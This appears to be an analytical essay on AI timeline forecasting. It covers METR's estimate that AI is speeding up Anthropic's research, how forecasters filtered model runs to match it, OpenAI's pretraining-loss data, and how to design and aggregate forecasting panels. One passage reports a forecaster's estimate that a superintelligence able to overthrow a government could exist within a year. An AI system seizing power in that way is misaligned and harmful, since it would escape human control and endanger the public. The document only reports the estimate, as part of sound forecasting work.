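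Recent evidence therefore supports an earlier start to takeoff much more strongly than it supports a short takeoff. A forecaster can separate these judgments by giving each view of takeoff its own probability. Suppose ASI has a 70% chance of arriving within two years of a SAR if software is enough, and a 10% chance if it has to wait for chips or outside data. If the two views are equally likely, the overall chance is 40%. Learning that a SAR will arrive a year sooner makes those two years start earlier, but it doesn't change the 40% unless it also reveals something about the bottlenecks.

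In November, Lifland and colleagues cited a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which superintelligence is about a year away if software alone can sustain the acceleration.

### The resulting dates

For the December 2025 model, Kokotajlo's all-things-considered median for the time from AC to ASI was 1.5 years, and Lifland's was 2 years. Both medians are much shorter than the five years in the median run with Lifland's inputs. Adding them to the forecasters' August medians for the AC gives May 2029 for Kokotajlo and January 2032 for Lifland. These dates only roughly indicate their views on ASI, because they are sums of medians and the takeoff estimates are older than the AC estimates.

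The sums also predate the November revision, in which the project's forecasters moved their dates earlier. Other forecasters have given dates for superintelligence itself. Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects it by 2030. Sentinel's median of medians, also from 2026, is 2031.

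## What to do when evidence contradicts the model

In November 2026, new evidence about the pace of AI research contradicted the model behind the AI Futures Project's August forecasts. When this happens, a forecaster can doubt the evidence, look for model settings that fit it, or doubt the model. The project's forecasters accepted most of the evidence and published new dates five days after it appeared.

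### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence came from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news site's summary of the assessment.

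Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

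Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who saw only the released models could still explain their scores by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview. METR also had scores for unreleased models, which made a lasting change in the pace of progress more plausible.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

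Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, so the redactions mostly hid its reasons for them.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the private version of its August risk report, estimated the acceleration at just below 2x and said that figure was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in that report. These figures agree well, but they all come from one company's data, so an error in the data would affect all of them.

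### From 1.9x to 1.7x

The AI Futures Project's model simulates how much AI itself speeds up progress, so the forecasters needed to separate AI's contribution from everything else. They arrived at 1.7x. A short calculation from METR's figures gives the same result:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

This assumes that the contributions of AI and other factors add up. If they multiply instead, AI's part is 1.9 to the power of 0.8, or 1.67. The choice of formula therefore hardly matters, but the two inputs do:

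| Overall acceleration | AI causes 50% of it | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.24x | 1.3x |
| 1.4x | 1.2x | 1.32x | 1.4x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x | 1.9x |
| 3x | 2x | 2.6x | 3x |

METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of either 1.3x or 3x, so its evidence does not rule out any value in the table.

According to Lifland and colleagues, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's from August, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026. Other forecasters had also expected less; Ryan Greenblatt, according to Mowshowitz, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. A forecaster who accepted the top two rows of the table would have had little discrepancy to explain.

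### Keeping only the runs that match

The forecasters accepted the 1.7x and asked which of their model's simulated histories agreed with it. Instead of reading the median date from all the model's runs, they discarded every run in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 didn't match METR's estimate. Seven invented runs show the effect:

| Run | AI speed-up in May 2026 | AI speed-up in November 2026 | SAR arrives |
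|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.05x | 1.1x | 2036 |
| B | 1.1x | 1.2x | 2032 |
| C | 1.1x | 1.3x | 2030 |
| D | 1.2x | 1.4x | January 2029 |
| E | 1.2x | 1.7x | August 2027 |
| F | 1.1x | 1.7x | March 2027 |
| G | 1.05x | 1.7x | January 2027 |

The median of all seven dates is January 2029. Only runs E, F and G reach 1.7x in November, and their median is March 2027. If the forecaster also requires a speed-up of 1.2x in May, only run E qualifies, and the date moves to August 2027.

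The real model behaved the same way. When the forecasters kept only the runs with 1.7x in November, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) was February 2027. When they also required 1.2x in May, the median moved later, because the remaining runs had been growing more slowly. Going from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months means the gain over 1x doubled every 3.3 months. A run that started from 1.1x in May had to double its gain every 2.1 months to reach 1.7x, and that faster growth would lead to a SAR sooner.

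Filtering has an advantage over shifting the old forecast earlier. Each surviving run keeps its own combination of inputs, so whatever made its progress fast before November also affects what happens afterwards. The runs also continue past the SAR, so the forecaster can read off a date for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) under the same conditions.

### Whether the surviving runs are the right ones

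Filtering treats METR's estimate as exact. Bayes' rule would instead weight each run by how well it explains an uncertain estimate. Suppose that 4% of the runs have a speed-up of 1.7x and the rest have 1.25x. If METR's estimate has a standard error of 0.15, the fast runs' share of the total weight rises from 4% to 79%. If the standard error is 0.35, their share rises to only 9%.

The larger error is closer to METR's own view of its uncertainty. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3x, which implies only 1.24x from AI if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. Someone who fully trusted the August model should therefore have concluded that METR's figure was probably too high and moved their dates only a little.

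The forecasters had good reason not to trust the model that much. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in it and reserved 20% for the possibility that AI speeds up research in ways the model leaves out. A speed-up of at least 1.7x has a 4% chance under the model and a 40% chance under the alternative. If the speed-up really is that large, the forecaster's confidence in the model falls from 80% to 29%.

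A forecaster who has lost that much confidence in the model should hesitate to use it for the next forecast. The runs that pass the filter lie at the edge of what the forecasters had thought possible, and they may produce the right speed-up for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the model's failure, including wrong inputs and missing mechanisms, but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

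Forecasters can test the surviving runs by checking what else has to be true in them. In the median run, AI's research taste already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. The evidence for that is mixed. Claude Opus 5 did well in P-Zero Research's preliminary tests, but when models designed tests of AI, METR found no use for them.

If today's AI speeds up research mainly by writing code and running experiments, the filter has selected model runs that overestimate AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments. The February 2027 forecast would then be too early, since taste is the main thing a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) needs. A company can test this by having AIs and human researchers choose experiments for the same project and comparing the results.

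### Simpler extrapolations

The forecasters also used several methods that don't need the full model:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
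| Extend the labor uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain acceleration | Some time in 2027 |

The date for research taste depends on whether the forecaster allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The date for the speed-up per index point depends on how much AI was already contributing a year ago. It is December if staff surveys are accurate, and July if the whole speed-up came in the past year.

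The filtered model's date of February 2027 is at least five months earlier than any specific month in the table. This is partly because its surviving runs have high research taste, and partly because the model lets AI keep speeding up its own development, which most of the simpler methods leave out. A forecaster who expects that acceleration to compound should treat the simpler methods' dates as somewhat late.

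The latest date comes from staff reports of labor uplift. Staff may well overestimate the uplift, as people did in METR's earlier studies. But the method also assumes steady exponential growth, which the forecasters consider too cautious, so the two errors would at least partly cancel.

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires a much larger uplift in labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if training compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to achieve that doubling. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

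If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better software, and only labor increases, labor has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up, so a 2x to 3x speed-up requires 4x to 9x as much labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift in labor has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates, with much uncertainty, that the necessary uplift reaches about 10x after several months. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff suggest an uplift of about 12x.

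Greenblatt's formula, which omits this last step, gives about 5.3x for a doubling. With Kokotajlo's August inputs (an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder, or AC, and a five-month doubling time), a coding uplift of 5.3x in early November would put the AC in late September 2027, while an uplift of 10x would put it in mid-April. Both uplift figures are for research labor as a whole, and coding uplift is probably higher, which would make the dates earlier.

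Like the August methods, these methods overlap too much for their agreement to be strong confirmation. Most depend on about a year of data from Anthropic, and several use METR's estimate of AI's contribution.

### Other causes of the acceleration

The most serious objection concerns what caused the change at Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's assessment by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores also began rising about twice as fast, but not until late 2025.

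Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar factor. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 to AI agents, because the agents of that time were too weak. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration a year later shouldn't have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning.

If AI caused only 20% of the acceleration, it would be speeding up progress by 1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 1.18x. That would fit Greenblatt's expectations for 2026 and remove most of the reason for filtering the model. METR accepts that other factors mattered in late 2025, but it thinks AI now accounts for most of the faster pace. Most of its evidence for this change is redacted. METR also quotes at least one Anthropic researcher who preferred a non-AI explanation, which is also redacted.

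The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with different assumptions. One version has a jump when Mythos Preview arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the factor is 1.69. With AI's share at 80%, these slopes imply an AI speed-up of about 1.5x. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently.

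More months of data should help separate these explanations. A one-time improvement in training methods would leave scores rising in a straight line at the new rate, while compounding help from AI would make the line keep steepening. If the gain over 1x grew from 0.2 in May 2026 to 0.7 in November, and grows by the same factor in the next six months, the speed-up from AI will be about 3.5x by May 2027. A difference that large should be visible even with METR's wide margins of error, if Anthropic's benchmarks are still hard enough to measure it and METR gets access again.

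### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later in November, a different company, OpenAI, published evidence of an acceleration using a different measure, pretraining loss. This measure scores how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

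Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year.

This evidence supports the view that AI research sped up in 2026. nostalgebraist's explanation can't directly account for it, because pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

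The sudden drop may still have a cause other than AI. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Some of the drop could therefore reflect delayed progress. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation.

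A rough calculation shows how much a delay could matter. On the two fitted lines, the loss fell by about 0.16 between February 2024 and November 2026. That averages about 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier rate instead of seven times. If research stalled, even a factor of three would be too high, because the earlier rate includes the stalled years.

The loss data also can't produce a date for superintelligence on their own. Nobody knows what pretraining loss a SAR would have, and a model's ability to do research depends heavily on reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. The data are modest evidence of a faster pace across the industry, but they provide little evidence of how much AI contributed to it, which is the number the filtered model needs. Kaplan responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in December, so outsiders can now compare the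 two companies.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues did not simply adopt the filtered model's date. They thought that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, a SAR would likely arrive in 2027 and TED-AI had a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027, when it is only a serious possibility. The assessment itself led Mowshowitz to make only minor changes. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

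The disagreement with the AI Futures Project is smaller than it looks, because a moderate difference in how much two forecasters trust the filtered model can put one above 50% and the other below. Suppose a SAR has a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if the filtered model is right, 50% if the simple extrapolations are a better guide, and 20% if METR's estimate is misleading. A forecaster who gives these possibilities weights of 40%, 30% and 30% gets an overall chance of 57%, while one who gives them weights of 20%, 40% and 40% gets 46%.

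In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence or something close to it, assuming no slowdown, and cites METR's assessment as substantial evidence. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a 1 in 3 chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

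Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he recalls arguing for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities, and that this limits their usefulness. That history makes his forecast more informative than another early date from a long-standing optimist about AI progress, though it doesn't strengthen his argument for 2030.

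The researcher Ege Erdil remains more sceptical. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that a self-reinforcing acceleration of AI research will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

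Evidence four times as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on Erdil's would move Erdil from 20% to 50%. In the doubling-time example, one year of measurements provided slightly stronger evidence than that. If the speed-up at Anthropic keeps growing through 2027, Erdil should move a long way towards Kokotajlo, and if it levels off, Kokotajlo should move towards Erdil.

Several of these revisions followed the same report, and none of the public forecasts could draw on the full evidence behind it. If there is a 25% chance that METR greatly overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, there is also a 25% chance that fifty forecasters who accepted the estimate are all too early, however closely their dates agree. Before combining their forecasts, it would help to ask each of them what date they would give if AI's share were 20% instead of 80%.

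## Asking several forecasters the same question

AI Impacts worded a question about AI in two ways and put each version to researchers drawn at random from the same group. The answers to the two versions were almost 70 years apart. Averaging answers to two different questions doesn't answer either one, so anyone assembling a panel has to settle the milestone, the form of the answer and the conditions before asking for any dates. The panel's forecast also depends on who is on it and whether they see one another's forecasts before giving their own.

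### All tasks or all occupations

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the survey, which AI Impacts ran in October 2023. It had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had recently published at top AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Averaging a curve fitted to each person's answers gave these dates:

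| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2027 | 2047 |
| All occupations | 2037 | 2116 |

The date forecast for machines being able to do every occupation was more than 60 years later than the date for every task, as it had been in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016 and 2022. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

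Grace and colleagues don't know why the occupations group gave later dates. They told only the tasks group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They also gave the occupations group warm-up questions, which asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked for a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. In the paper's first version, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested two more explanations. People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or they may forecast when employers will adopt the machines, although the instructions said to ignore adoption. Dropping the warm-up questions for half of the occupations group could test whether they led to later dates.

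In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) merges the two sets of answers and, with a different averaging method, gets a median of 2073. Merging stops people from picking the more convenient date, and Adamczewski found that the tasks result had been reported far more widely than the other. But a merged date makes sense only if both groups were forecasting the same event, and they may not have been, because only one question had a condition attached.

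Neither question was about superintelligence. Beating human workers is a lower standard than being much better than the best humans, but "every task" includes physical work, which a system doesn't have to do to count as superintelligent.

The forecasts are also outdated. The 2047 figure was 13 years earlier than the previous survey's, from 14 months before. The respondents thought AI would need 27 years for an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and AI solved one within three. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but doesn't appear to have published the results, which its methods *FAQ* listed as "coming soon" in October 2025.

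Other surveys have used easier milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the milestone was machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Forecasters could therefore ignore the hardest tasks.

A question can also be about the panel's future opinions instead of the milestone itself. The organizers of the LEAP panel asked its members to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been closest to a "rapid" scenario. The experts' average answer was 23%. The organizers originally reported this as the probability of rapid progress, and corrected the wording in November 2025 after readers objected. An expert who was sure that progress would not be rapid would still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to disagree.

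### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the other half for the chance by given dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For the milestone of AI being able to do all tasks, the first group's forecasts reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34, which is 2040 and 2057 counting from 2023. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

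The difference is just as clear in the median answers that Adamczewski calculated before fitting any curves:

| | People asked for years | People asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| All occupations | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Nobody knows which form of the question is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. Each form may influence the answers. Listing dates up to 50 years ahead makes distant dates seem reasonable, while asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% implies that it will eventually get that high.

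With both forms, it is also hard to record the belief that the event may never happen. Someone who gives AI only a 70% chance of ever doing every task cannot name a year by which the chance reaches 90%. Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a year, and AI Impacts entered these answers as 100 million years. In the other form, a person who gives a 50% chance within 40 years might think that if the event hasn't happened by then, it will happen soon afterwards, or that it probably never will.

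Some people misread the form. Grace and colleagues had to discard answers from 206 people whose probabilities fell as the dates got later. The probability of arrival by a given date can't fall as the date gets later, so these people may have been giving the chance for each period separately. Respondents typed numbers into boxes and never saw the resulting curve, so they had no chance to notice the mistake. With a small panel, an organizer can ask each forecaster in both forms, draw the curve, and let the forecaster correct any contradictions.

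### Stating the conditions

Even close colleagues can assume different conditions when forecasting the same milestone. The AI Futures Project's forecasters did so until August 2026, when they agreed to assume development "as fast as is technically feasible".

When forecasters answer different questions, the average of their answers is misleading even if they agree about everything. Suppose two forecasters both think that a slowdown is 30% likely and would cut the chance of superintelligence by 2030 from 50% to 20%. One reports 50%, the chance if there is no slowdown, and the other reports 41%, the overall chance. The average, 45.5%, would be the right overall figure for someone who thinks a slowdown is 15% likely, but both forecasters think it is 30% likely.

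The organizer can't work out afterwards, from the published overall forecasts, what each forecaster assumed about a slowdown. Two forecasters might both give an overall chance of 41%. The first is certain that nobody will slow development. The second thinks there is an even chance that governments or companies will slow it, and gives 62% if they don't and 20% if they do. The first is more doubtful about the technology, giving 41% without a slowdown where the second gives 62%, but an organizer who has only the overall figures would think they agreed.

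The condition needs precise wording. AI Impacts' tasks group assumed no "major negative disruption" to science, which rules out a world war but perhaps not a law that limits the size of training runs. A forecaster told only to assume that governments don't intervene might still allow for a war that stops the supply of chips. A fall in investment is harder to classify, since it is neither a catastrophe nor a deliberate slowdown. It seems best to tell panelists to include that possibility in their forecasts.

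In its 2025 pilot survey, METR avoided the problem by giving its 8 experts and 10 superforecasters explicit hypothetical situations to forecast from. An organizer asking about superintelligence should request both a conditional curve, which is better for comparing views about technology, and an unconditional one, which anyone making plans needs.

### Choosing the panel

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, surveyed the people who were coming. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Among the 59 who let the organizers share their answers, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and half the answers lay between 2031 and 2036. Several people said they gave later dates because the definition included physical jobs. One would have given a date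 one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

The organizers defined an automatable job in almost the same words as AI Impacts, so the closest comparison is with the researchers' date of 2116 for all occupations. The gap is 83 years, but it doesn't measure how far safety leaders differ from other researchers, because the summit's milestone left out the hardest tenth of jobs and its organizers asked for years, which had produced earlier dates in AI Impacts' survey. They also asked more than two years later, and the researchers' date for all occupations had moved 48 years between 2022 and 2023.

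Some of the gap surely comes from who answered the survey. People who think advanced AI is a century away have little reason to work on AI safety, so few of them become leaders in the field. One critic guessed that the people invited represented only about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

Open surveys have a similar weakness, because people who seek out a survey on AI forecasting probably expect AI to advance quickly. The AI Futures Project lets anyone take its yearly forecasting survey. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast in the previous round was 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task.

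AI Impacts tried harder to avoid self-selection. It wrote to every researcher it could reach from six publication venues, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and offered $50 for taking part, but only 15% responded. Suppose 50% of respondents think a milestone will probably arrive by 2047, but only 40% of nonrespondents do. The true share among all the researchers contacted would then be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40%, or 41.5%.

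AI Impacts couldn't check the opinions of people who never answered, but it could partly check for this by comparing groups. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as researchers in general, and those who did expected machines to do all tasks 11 years sooner than other respondents. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the survey's date earlier.

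A broad sample may also include few people who have thought hard about the question. Only 7.6% of AI Impacts' respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The summit's attendees had probably thought about it far more, but many of them had read the same arguments. Superforecasters are another option, and they may disagree with both groups. When analysts fed answers from a 2022 tournament into an existing model, the superforecasters' answers implied a median date of 2060 for advanced AI, and the experts' answers implied 2046.

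Since each group has its own bias, an organizer should publish a separate result for each group. A mixed panel's combined forecast can depend on who accepted the invitation. If ten safety leaders all say 2033 and five researchers all say 2047, the median is 2033, but it would be 2047 if there were five safety leaders and ten researchers.

### Answering before discussing

A large panel is useful because individual errors partly cancel out, but they cancel much less if the panelists share the same errors. If every pair of forecasters has errors with a correlation of *ρ*, a panel of *n* is worth as much as this many independent forecasters:

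*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, 59 forecasters are worth about two independent ones, and adding more people can never raise that above two.

Forecasters can influence one another's forecasts before anyone surveys them. In his August forecast, for example, Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland's view of how fast coding uplift was growing, so pooling their dates counts some of Lifland's opinion twice. An organizer can reduce the overlap by asking each panelist for two forecasts, one based on their own reasoning and one that also takes other people's views into account, and pooling only the first.

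Discussion also has advantages. It can expose a misread question, bring out evidence that only one panelist knows, and show people how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their view on timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much". Yet when researchers estimated how long it would be until AI had a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks, the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 years to 50.

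The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to keep these advantages while limiting the pressure to conform. Panelists first answer alone. An organizer then sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, without names, and the panelists may revise their answers, sometimes over several rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, a panelist can't defer to the most famous person in the group and has less reason to feel embarrassed about changing their mind.

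People can move toward the middle even when their forecasts are anonymous. Suppose five panelists first give 2029, 2031, 2034, 2040 and 2060, then each moves halfway toward the median after seeing it. The median is still 2034, but the range has shrunk from 31 years to 15.5, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Publishing only the final round would make the panel look more certain than it was. It is better to publish both rounds and to ask everyone who moved what argument or fact persuaded them.

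### A model question

The question below uses the AI Futures Project's standard for superintelligence, slightly simplified. Panelists should answer it alone, before any discussion.

To ask several forecasters the same question, a survey can define superintelligence as an AI system, released or not, that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Virtually all" means the work in at least 95% of the jobs that people in the United States now do remotely. "Much better" means that the AI's lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional. Physical work doesn't count. Forecasters first assume that no government or company deliberately slows AI development and that no war or other catastrophe seriously disrupts it, but they assume nothing about investment. They then give the chance that superintelligence never arrives, the years by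 the end of which there is a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance that it has arrived (or "never" for any percentage that the chance will not reach), and the chance that it has arrived by the end of 2030, 2035 and 2045. They answer the same questions again for the world as they actually expect it to be, including any slowdowns and catastrophes. Finally, they say whose forecasts influenced their answers and what they would have said without them.

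Question 3 repeats part of question 2 in the other form, so the organizer can spot contradictions and ask the forecaster to resolve them. The invented forecaster whose arrival curve levels off at 80% would write 20% for question 1 and might write 2028, 2030, 2035, 2067 and "never" for question 2. If they then gave a 40% chance by the end of 2035 in question 3, that would conflict with their answer to question 2, and the organizer should ask which one they meant.

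## Taking the median of the forecasters' medians

The quickest way to combine the median dates given by a panel's forecasters is to put them in order and take the middle one. Sentinel did this in April 2026. Its estimate is a good worked example because the individual dates are public and the first figure Sentinel published was wrong.

### Sentinel's estimate and its correction

In the newsletter's April 6 issue, Sempere (2026) gave the team's forecast of the year AI would become much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no slowdown or catastrophe. The headline forecast was a range of 2028 to 2050, with a median of medians of 2039. Sentinel later crossed out 2039 and put 2031 next to it, and published a correction in the April 13 issue.

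When a reader asked what had happened and what the individual forecasts were, Sentinel replied that 2039 was an "error/typo" and that the five medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. It didn't explain how the error arose. Since 2039 is exactly halfway between 2028 and 2050, someone may have mistakenly taken the midpoint of the range instead of the median, though the match could be a coincidence.

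The lower end of the range, 2028, is also odd. Sentinel told another reader that its ranges normally run from the lowest individual estimate to the highest. The top of this range matches the highest median, but nobody on the list said 2028, as the reader who had asked for the medians pointed out. The discrepancy hardly affects the headline date of 2031. If Sentinel left a sixth forecaster who said 2028 off the list, the median of medians should be 2030.5. If one of the two forecasters listed at 2030 really said 2028, it is still 2031.

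The loose definition of superintelligence could matter more. When a reader asked for a more concrete definition, Sentinel also suggested comparing AI with companies, countries and other teams of people, which would be a higher standard than beating the best individual. Taking the median doesn't average out these differences in interpretation. Suppose the forecasters at 2038 and 2050 took "every cognitive task" literally, and would both say 2032 under a looser reading. The headline would stay at 2031 if they switched. If the other three instead switched to the strict reading and each added five years, it would move to 2036.

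Sentinel published no new estimate in its next two issues. The April figure is now out of date, as it came seven months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. By November 19, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as early as 2027.

### How far one forecaster can move the headline

The table shows the median and mean of the five dates, and what happens to both when one forecaster changes their answer or drops out.

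| Change to the panel | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2031 | 2035.8 |
| The 2050 forecaster says 2100 | 2031 | 2045.8 |
| The 2050 forecaster says "never" | 2031 | No finite value |
| The 2031 forecaster says 2028 | 2030 | 2035.2 |
| The 2031 forecaster says 2038 | 2038 | 2037.2 |
| One of the 2030 forecasters is absent | 2034.5 | 2037.3 |
| The 2050 forecaster is absent | 2030.5 | 2032.3 |

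How late the latest forecast is does not affect the median. A forecaster who gives superintelligence less than a 50% chance of ever arriving has no median date, but their forecast can be entered as "never" and ranked after every date. The headline forecast would be "never" only if at least three of the five forecasts were.

The median is much more sensitive to forecasts near the middle. If the forecaster whose median is 2031 changes it to 2038, the headline moves by the full seven years, while the mean moves by less than a year and a half. Because the neighboring medians are 2030 and 2038, a change by any one forecaster can move the headline at most one year earlier or seven years later. If two forecasters changed their minds together, it could move as late as 2050.

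A change in who answers can also look like a change of opinion. If one of the 2030 forecasters missed a week, the panel's median would move three and a half years later even though nobody had changed their forecast. The mean varies even more. Leaving out each forecaster in turn gives medians from 2030.5 to 2034.5 and means from 2032.3 to 2037.3. Anyone comparing two of a panel's forecasts should recalculate both using only the people who answered both times.

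The median of medians can also stay the same when most of the panel changes its forecasts. Suppose new evidence leads the 2030 forecasters to say 2028, the 2038 forecaster to say 2033 and the 2050 forecaster to say 2040. Four of the five have shortened their timelines, and the mean has fallen by almost four years, but the median of medians is still 2031, so newsletter readers who saw only that number wouldn't know that any forecasts had changed.

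For this panel, using the median instead of the mean makes the headline date nearly five years earlier. That is about three times as far as Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) in their April revision. The choice matters less when the forecasters' estimates are closer together. A week before its superintelligence forecast, Sentinel forecast the highest price that Brent crude oil would reach in April. The mean of the forecasters' medians was $144 and the median was $140.

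Since the choice can matter so much, an organizer should make it before seeing the answers. Sentinel's method varies by question, but it usually combines estimates with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. This is awkward for dates because the result depends on the year the forecaster starts counting from. Counted from 2026, the five waits are 4, 4, 5, 12 and 24 years. Their geometric mean is 7.5 years, which gives a date of 2033.5. The geometric mean of the calendar years is 2035.8. The median is 2031 either way. The issue that corrected the superintelligence forecast also included an average date, December 15, 2026, for the first open-source AI as capable as Claude Mythos, so readers can't assume that every date in the newsletter is a median.

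### What the median of medians means

With an odd number of forecasters, the median of their medians is the date at which a combined arrival curve first reaches 50%. The curve's value at each date is the median of the forecasters' probabilities that superintelligence will have arrived by then.

Three invented forecasters, A, B and C, show how this works:

| By the end of | A | B | C | Middle probability |
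|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 50% | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| 2033 | 70% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 2040 | 85% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 2060 | 92% | 90% | 60% | 90% |

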